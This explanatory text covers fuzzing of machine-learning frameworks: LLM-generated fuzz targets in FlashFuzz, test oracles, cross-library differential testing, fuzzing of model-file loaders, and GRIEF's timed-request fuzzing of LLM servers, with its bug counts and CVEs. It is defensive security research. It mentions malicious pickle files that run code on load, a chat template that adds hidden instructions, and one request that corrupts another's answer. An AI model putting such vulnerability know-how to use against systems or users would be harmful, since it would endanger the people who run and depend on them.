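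An operator doesn't receive bytes. It receives tensors and settings that have to agree with each other, and most random combinations don't. TensorFlow's two-dimensional convolution shows how bad the odds are. It needs an input and a filter with four dimensions each, an input type from a list of six, matching channel counts, and four strides of which the first and last are 1. Suppose a target chose among 20 data types, between zero and four dimensions, and sizes and strides from 0 to 15, all at random. The probability of meeting these conditions would be

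1/5 × 1/5 × 6/20 × 1/16 × 1/16² ≈ 1/341,000.

Even at 870 tests a second, the operator would accept only about one input every six and a half minutes. The other tests would just run the same few lines of validation code.

### How FlashFuzz reads a tensor from 58 bytes

Qin and colleagues built FlashFuzz for their study of coverage-guided fuzzing. It uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.0 to write a C++ fuzz target for each framework function, then runs the target with an existing fuzzer, libFuzzer. Their worked example is PyTorch's `fmod`, which calculates the remainder after dividing each element of a tensor.

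The target reads the tensor's description from the start of the byte string and its elements from the bytes that follow. It turns arbitrary bytes into permitted values using the modulo operation, which gives the remainder after division. The first two bytes in the example are 0x13 and 0x0A, which are 19 and 10 in decimal.

| Bytes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 mod 12 = 7 | Data type number 7, float32 |
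| 2 | 10 mod 4 = 2 | Two dimensions |
| 3 to 10 | Two 4-byte numbers, each mod 16 | Shape (3, 4) |
| 11 to 58 | 3 × 4 elements of 4 bytes each | 48 bytes of values |

The target maps every value of the first byte to one of the 12 data types it supports, so no test is wasted on a type that doesn't exist. Changing one byte can still change how the target reads the rest of the input. If the first byte becomes 0x14, the type changes to int8 and the target reads only 12 bytes of values. If the second byte becomes 0x0B instead, the tensor gets a third dimension, so four bytes that used to be part of an element become a size, and all the later values shift.

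This layout also limits which bugs the target can find. No dimension can exceed 15, so the target can't build anything like the 65,536 by 65,536 tensor whose element count overflows a 32-bit counter. The byte string is 128 bytes long, and the target fills any missing elements with 1. In a float32 tensor of shape (15, 15, 15), the fuzzer would control about 28 of the 3,375 elements. Qin and colleagues chose small inputs to keep the tests fast.

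### Arguments that agree, and the flaws they hide

For convolution, the generated target uses a modulo operation to choose one of the six permitted data types. It sets the number of dimensions to four and the first and last strides to 1, regardless of the fuzzer's bytes. It copies the input's channel count into the filter's shape so that their channel counts always match.

All of this gets more tests past the validation code and into the kernel. But a target that always supplies four dimensions can't reveal a missing check for four dimensions, and one that always copies the channel count can't reveal a missing check for a mismatch. Mismatched shapes were one of the two largest groups in the study of 376 vulnerability records described earlier. FlashFuzz also keeps inputs that cause an ordinary error out of the queue, which steers the fuzzer further toward valid inputs.

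Qin and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by withholding material from the language model. Normally the model receives the function's documentation, a template for the target, and helper functions that read types, shapes and values from bytes. They tested 100 functions per framework for ten minutes each.

| What the language model received | PyTorch: valid inputs | Branches reached | Crashes | TensorFlow: valid inputs | Branches reached | Crashes |
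|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65% | 2,501 | 2 | 93% | 1,336 | 9 |
| No documentation | 34% | 1,985 | 2 | 61% | 593 | 9 |
| No helper functions | 77% | 1,140 | 0 | 76% | 581 | 0 |
| Neither | 24% | 420 | 0 | 54% | 356 | 1 |

Without the helper functions, PyTorch's share of valid inputs rose to 77%, but the fuzzer reached fewer than half as many branches and found neither crash. The model presumably wrote targets that tried a narrower range of safe inputs. Without the documentation, far fewer inputs were valid, but the fuzzer still found every crash. The crash counts are small, but they suggest a high share of valid inputs is a poor goal in itself.

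*Free Lunch for Testing* (2022) introduced FreeFuzz, which runs code from documentation, tests and published models, records the arguments, and alters them. The recorded arguments are valid because they come from working programs, but FreeFuzz could obtain them for only 1,158 of the 2,530 functions considered. It found 49 bugs. IvySyn fuzzes kernels by taking them over while the framework's own tests run. Orion instead favors invalid arguments of the kinds that caused past vulnerabilities.

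Centaur, from *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026), infers the rules for each function before it starts fuzzing. In ten-minute runs, it reached more code than every other tool in the comparison, except TitanFuzz on TensorFlow. TitanFuzz uses a language model to write its test programs, and these programs followed memory-layout rules for some of TensorFlow's hardware-optimized kernels, which Centaur had not inferred.

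### FlashFuzz's results

FlashFuzz produced working targets for 1,151 of 1,576 candidate PyTorch functions (73%) and 662 of 1,452 in TensorFlow (46%). If a target didn't compile or called the wrong function, FlashFuzz sent a description of the problem to the language model, which tried again. Most failures were targets that still didn't compile or link after the last attempt. Functions without a target aren't tested, so the results below exclude more than half of the TensorFlow candidates.

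Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with TitanFuzz and two tools that derive their inputs from kernel code, ACETest and PathFinder. Each comparison covered only the functions that both FlashFuzz and the other tool supported. The table lists FlashFuzz's figure first.

| Compared with | Valid inputs, PyTorch | Valid inputs, TensorFlow | Crashes, PyTorch | Crashes, TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
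| ACETest | 66% and 53% | 95% and 39% | 5 and 0 | 21 and 3 |
| PathFinder | 63% and 62% | 95% and 18% | 5 and 0 | 16 and 5 |
| TitanFuzz | 66% and 61% | 92% and 54% | 17 and 1 | 25 and 13 |

FlashFuzz covered up to 213% more branches than a competitor. On TensorFlow, though, it had only a marginal lead over TitanFuzz throughout and over ACETest after the first three minutes. Much of its advantage comes from speed. On the PyTorch functions that both FlashFuzz and TitanFuzz tested, FlashFuzz ran 244 million tests, about 870 a second, while TitanFuzz ran about 207,000 in total.

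The tools also find different crashes. FlashFuzz, the faster tool, found only one of the 13 TensorFlow crashes that TitanFuzz found, so a project that switched to it from TitanFuzz would have missed the other 12.

The researchers then ran each target for eight hours on newer versions, PyTorch 2.7.0 and TensorFlow 2.19.0. They counted 42 previously unknown bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had confirmed 41 of these and fixed eight, seven of them in PyTorch.

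### Crashes that disappear in Python

FlashFuzz calls the C++ functions directly, which is fast but can produce false alarms. PyTorch does much of its validation in C++, where a target can recognize the resulting error and treat the input as invalid. TensorFlow does some validation only in Python, so a C++ target bypasses those checks and may crash a function with arguments that an ordinary Python program could never pass to it.

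Qin and colleagues therefore reported a bug only if they could reproduce it from Python. They reran each crash, added diagnostic output, and used a language model to help translate the arguments into a Python program. This took 10 to 30 minutes per suspected bug, so the 47 reports sent to developers took roughly 8 to 24 hours, not counting the suspected bugs they dropped. PyTorch's developers rejected four of the reports and already knew about one.

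The Python test is sensible for deciding which reports developers should investigate, but it is less reliable as a security test because some programs use TensorFlow from C++ and never run the Python checks.

### How a test decides that something went wrong

An oracle is the rule testers use to judge a result. The simplest oracle is whether the program crashes, which requires no knowledge of the correct output. AddressSanitizer extends this oracle by turning many silent memory errors into crashes. Neither can detect a kernel that accesses only valid memory but returns the wrong numbers.

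Running the same operation on a CPU and a GPU can reveal wrong numerical results. FlashFuzz reports a problem if the results differ by more than a set tolerance or if only one device raises an error. It found 14 of its 42 bugs this way. In one case, TensorFlow's GPU code for adding a bias aborted on arguments that the CPU code accepted.

Some tolerance is necessary because correct programs can produce different results. *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes one harmless cause, in which a CPU calculates a × b / N and a GPU calculates a / N × b. The two expressions are equal in algebra but can give different results on a computer. In 16-bit floating point, the largest finite number is 65,504. If a, b and N are all 300, the first calculation reaches 90,000 at the intermediate step and returns infinity, while the second returns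 300.

*Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares independent implementations of the same function, because comparing a CPU with a GPU misses any mistake that both make. Its tool, XAMT, looks for functions that do the same job in seven libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and JAX. For instance, PyTorch's `clamp` and TensorFlow's `clip_by_value` both force values into a given range. XAMT runs the candidates on ordinary inputs and keeps those whose outputs agree, which left 676 groups containing 2,563 functions.

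XAMT then fuzzes each group for a minute, guided by disagreement rather than by coverage. If n libraries return outputs y_1 to y_n with the average ȳ, the score is

S = (1/n) Σ ‖y_i − ȳ‖² / (‖ȳ‖² + mε),

where m is the number of output elements and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If three libraries return 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2 and the squared distances from it are 1, 1 and 4. Their mean is 2, so the score is about 2/4 = 0.5. Three identical answers score zero. XAMT favors changes that raise the score, since a growing disagreement may lead to a bug.

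Duan and colleagues reproduced 72 discrepancies, only four of which were crashes, so testing only for crashes would have missed the other 68. In one of those, a TensorFlow function returned infinity near the edge of its valid range, where the correct answer was about 3.8. The researchers replayed 50 of the inconsistencies on a CPU and a GPU, and the two devices agreed every time. This is consistent with TransFuzz's results on silent bugs in PyTorch, although comparing the devices on different inputs might have exposed some of the same errors.

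Disagreement between libraries doesn't show which one is wrong, and three can have the same bug while a fourth is correct. The researchers therefore checked the documentation and, where possible, a reference such as NumPy. Developers had confirmed 25 of the 72 cases and fixed 23 of those. Another 41 were still pending, including all 27 about MindSpore, so the final number of real bugs is uncertain.

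Crashes still matter when fuzzers have better oracles. In tests on PyTorch 2.6, *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* reports 25 crashes for TransFuzz and seven for ACETest, the best of the older tools on that version.

### Why 257 bugs became eight CVEs

TensorScope, a tool by Deng and colleagues, also compares frameworks. It found 257 bugs in six of them, of which 177 were crashes and 80 were inconsistencies, mostly differences in precision. Developers acknowledged all of the bugs, but only eight CVEs resulted, or about 3%.

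Deng and colleagues point out that an attacker usually has to write a model that delivers the bad arguments, and that it may be unclear whether any model can. None of the fuzzers discussed so far tests whether a model can deliver them, or whether a flaw would meet TensorFlow's rule about benign production models.

Wrong results can do harm without a crash, but the demonstrated harm is modest. Deng and colleagues used the inconsistencies they found to reduce the accuracy of three models by 2.3% to 3.5% when a user converted them to another framework.

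The 42 bugs FlashFuzz found are just as mixed. Besides the 14 disagreements between devices, they include seven arithmetic errors that stop the program, eight invalid memory accesses and one memory overflow. Another is an inefficiency in PyTorch's `combinations` function, which lists the ways to choose r items from n. The function first builds all n^r ordered selections and then discards most of them. For groups of five from ten items, with repeats allowed, it creates 100,000 selections to return 2,002. With larger numbers, a valid call can exhaust a machine's memory. This matters for security if an untrusted user can choose n and r, but is otherwise only a nuisance.

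Researchers also use the word "vulnerability" differently. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) calls all 135 of Orion's findings vulnerabilities, although developers had confirmed only 76. Google's OSS-Fuzz service counts vulnerabilities and bugs separately. According to Ecosyste.ms, OSS-Fuzz had helped fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs by August 2023.

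### Fuzzing the loaders of model files

Yegorov, Kobrin and colleagues (2024), in *Python Fuzzing for Trustworthy Machine Learning Frameworks*, first analyzed the attack surface because a framework has far too many functions to fuzz them all. They separated a framework's core from the extensions and other libraries built around it, and included the third-party libraries that the core uses to parse stored data.

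They decided to fuzz mainly through Python, since one call tests the Python function, the binding and the native code together. Their targets therefore concentrate on functions that open files:

| Software | What the target calls | Distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.13 | `torch.jit.load`, which loads TorchScript models | 2 |
| h5py 3.8.0, which Keras uses for HDF5 files | The function that opens a file | 1 |
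| TensorFlow 2.11 | Functions for files, audio, images, text and Keras | 0 |

The PyTorch target mostly just writes the fuzzer's bytes to a file and loads it with PyTorch. The loader interprets the bytes itself, so the target needs no modulo arithmetic. Fuzzing stopped after 24 hours, or earlier if an hour passed without new coverage, so the zero result for TensorFlow is only weak evidence that its parsers are sound.

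Both PyTorch crashes were in FlatBuffers, a third-party library that PyTorch used to read one of its model formats. PyTorch's *Segmentation fault in flatbuffers when parsing malformed modules* explains that FlatBuffers skips bounds checks when reading, for speed, so programs must verify untrusted data first. PyTorch didn't do this until the fix, which verifies the whole buffer before parsing. The h5py crash was an out-of-bounds read in the underlying HDF5 library, for which the researchers also proposed a fix.

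The fuzzer recorded far more crashes than the table shows, saving 345 crashing files for PyTorch and 190 for h5py. Sydr-Fuzz, the researchers' set of tools, reruns each file and compares the stack traces, which list the functions active when the program crashed. It removes functions that belong to the fuzzer or to standard libraries, then counts identical traces as one bug. This reduced the PyTorch files to two bugs and the h5py files to one.

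Fuzzing PyTorch's loaders kept revealing missing checks. A later change, *Add security guards to avoid crashes in torch::jit module*, addressed several more crashes that a contributor found with Sydr-Fuzz. Developers also fixed an invalid heap read after fuzzing PyTorch's lite interpreter, which runs models on phones.

### Public fuzzing programs

A single fuzzing run doesn't test later changes to the code, so OSS-Fuzz rebuilds projects and keeps testing them as they change, and reports failures to the developers. Pak (2021) explains in *how to write python fuzzer for tensorflow* how contributors can add TensorFlow targets to it. The simplest target passes random data to one function. For operators with several arguments, a helper class turns the data into the types they need, such as lists of integers or true/false values, much as FlashFuzz's helper functions do.

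Fuzz targets in a public program don't necessarily test the riskiest code. An undated copy of TensorFlow's fuzzing directory includes some operator targets, but many others test small utilities that join file paths, replace text or decode base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Yegorov and colleagues found such targets unpromising. TensorFlow also had targets for decoding images and audio, which are much closer to what a stranger can send, but compilation problems had kept them out of OSS-Fuzz.

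Yegorov and colleagues got those targets to compile and found a bug in the WAV decoder that could make it loop forever. WAV is one of the eight formats that TensorFlow's developers consider safe for untrusted data. PyTorch had no targets in OSS-Fuzz at the time, so the researchers wrote their own, including some for torchvision.

llama.cpp's targets match its entry points better. A report by Fuzz Introspector (2025), a tool that shows which code each OSS-Fuzz target reaches, lists one that runs through the GGUF parser and into the code that loads the vocabulary and the model. Fuzz Introspector (2026) lists another for chat templates, which reached about 71% of the functions it could have reached. Decoder libraries have their own programs. AOMedia, for example, documents how to run the fuzz tests for libavif, its library for AVIF images, and how to repeat a failed test from the number that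 seeded it.

### What a fuzzer accepts as normal

Fuzzing is bad at detecting the most dangerous property of model files, which is that loading one can run arbitrary code. Yegorov and colleagues' Python targets use Atheris, which reports a failure only when Python raises an uncaught exception or a sanitizer stops the program. If a malicious pickle file runs a system command and then returns a working model, there is no exception or invalid memory access, so Atheris reports no failure.

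When a restricted loader correctly rejects a malicious file, it raises an exception, which Atheris reports as a failure unless the fuzz target catches it.

For the same reason, fuzzing misses SavedModel graphs that read files or use the network, and most of the flaws in Keras's `safe_mode`. The loader also behaved as coded when an old file format bypassed PyTorch's `weights_only` restriction. Random changes to a file are unlikely to produce the name of a useful function, but a better fuzzer wouldn't solve the problem, because the oracle would still classify the outcome as normal. Digregorio and colleagues found flaws in Keras and Skops by manually reading the code.

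Detecting such behavior requires a rule about what loading a model may do, such as RE-MOAT's short lists of expected actions. Ordinary fuzzing is still useful for the restricted loaders because they can also have memory errors. For example, a sanitizer can report mistakes like the missing size check in PyTorch's restricted loader. With chat templates, a fuzzer can likewise find a crash in the template engine but can't recognize a template that adds hidden instructions.

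### Fuzzing a server with timed requests

A flaw in a language-model server may depend on several requests at once, because the server processes requests in batches and reuses cached results among them. GRIEF, the fuzzer presented in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), therefore takes as input a timed series of events, in which a client may send a request, cancel it, disconnect or wait.

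GRIEF changes the timing of events, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different series. It chooses which series to develop further based on the server's response times, memory use and cache activity, whereas an ordinary fuzzer would use coverage. Every request is valid, so the server has no malformed input to reject.

The result is hard to judge because a language model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt. When GRIEF flags a suspicious answer, it replays the request under controlled conditions and finds the first word, or part of a word, that differs. It then compares the log-probabilities the model gives the two alternatives. If the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.40, the log-probabilities differ by ln(0.41/0.40) ≈ 0.02, and rounding could easily have changed which alternative the model chose. If they are 0.90 and 0.01, the log-probabilities differ by ln(90) ≈ 4.5,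 which suggests that something in the server altered the original answer.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang and report 15 vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVEs. The researchers' breakdown by type covers 13 of the 15:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts the answer to another | 7 | 7 |
| One client slows down everybody else | 4 | 2 |
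| The server crashes or stops responding | 2 | 1 |

Only the last row would reliably trigger a crash oracle. In a replay of one corruption flaw, a model was asked to add 24, 48 and 15. It answered 87 when the request ran alone, but when a particular kind of request ran alongside, it left out the 24 and answered 63. The answer was fluent and the server reported no error. Three unrelated attack prompts all produced the same wrong answer, so the attacker couldn't control what it would be. This flaw therefore looks better suited to sabotage than to stealing data.

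In vLLM, a single client that sent one valid request at a time could almost stop the service for other clients. Other clients' requests normally began to receive a reply after about 12 milliseconds. During 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of those requests received any reply, typically after about 19 seconds. The service recovered when the interference ended. Zhao and colleagues used a very small model on a fast GPU, so an overloaded machine is unlikely to be the cause.

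GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes. A mixture of valid requests made the server's record of active adapters differ from the adapters it had loaded, and a failed assertion then stopped the process. The server kept answering other requests for a while before it crashed, so its logs gave little indication of the cause. Because GRIEF had saved the full series of requests with its timing, the researchers could reproduce the crash in about ten seconds.

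GRIEF sends its requests through the documented client interface, so it doesn't test the internal ports where LMCache and several other servers unpickled messages from untrusted senders.
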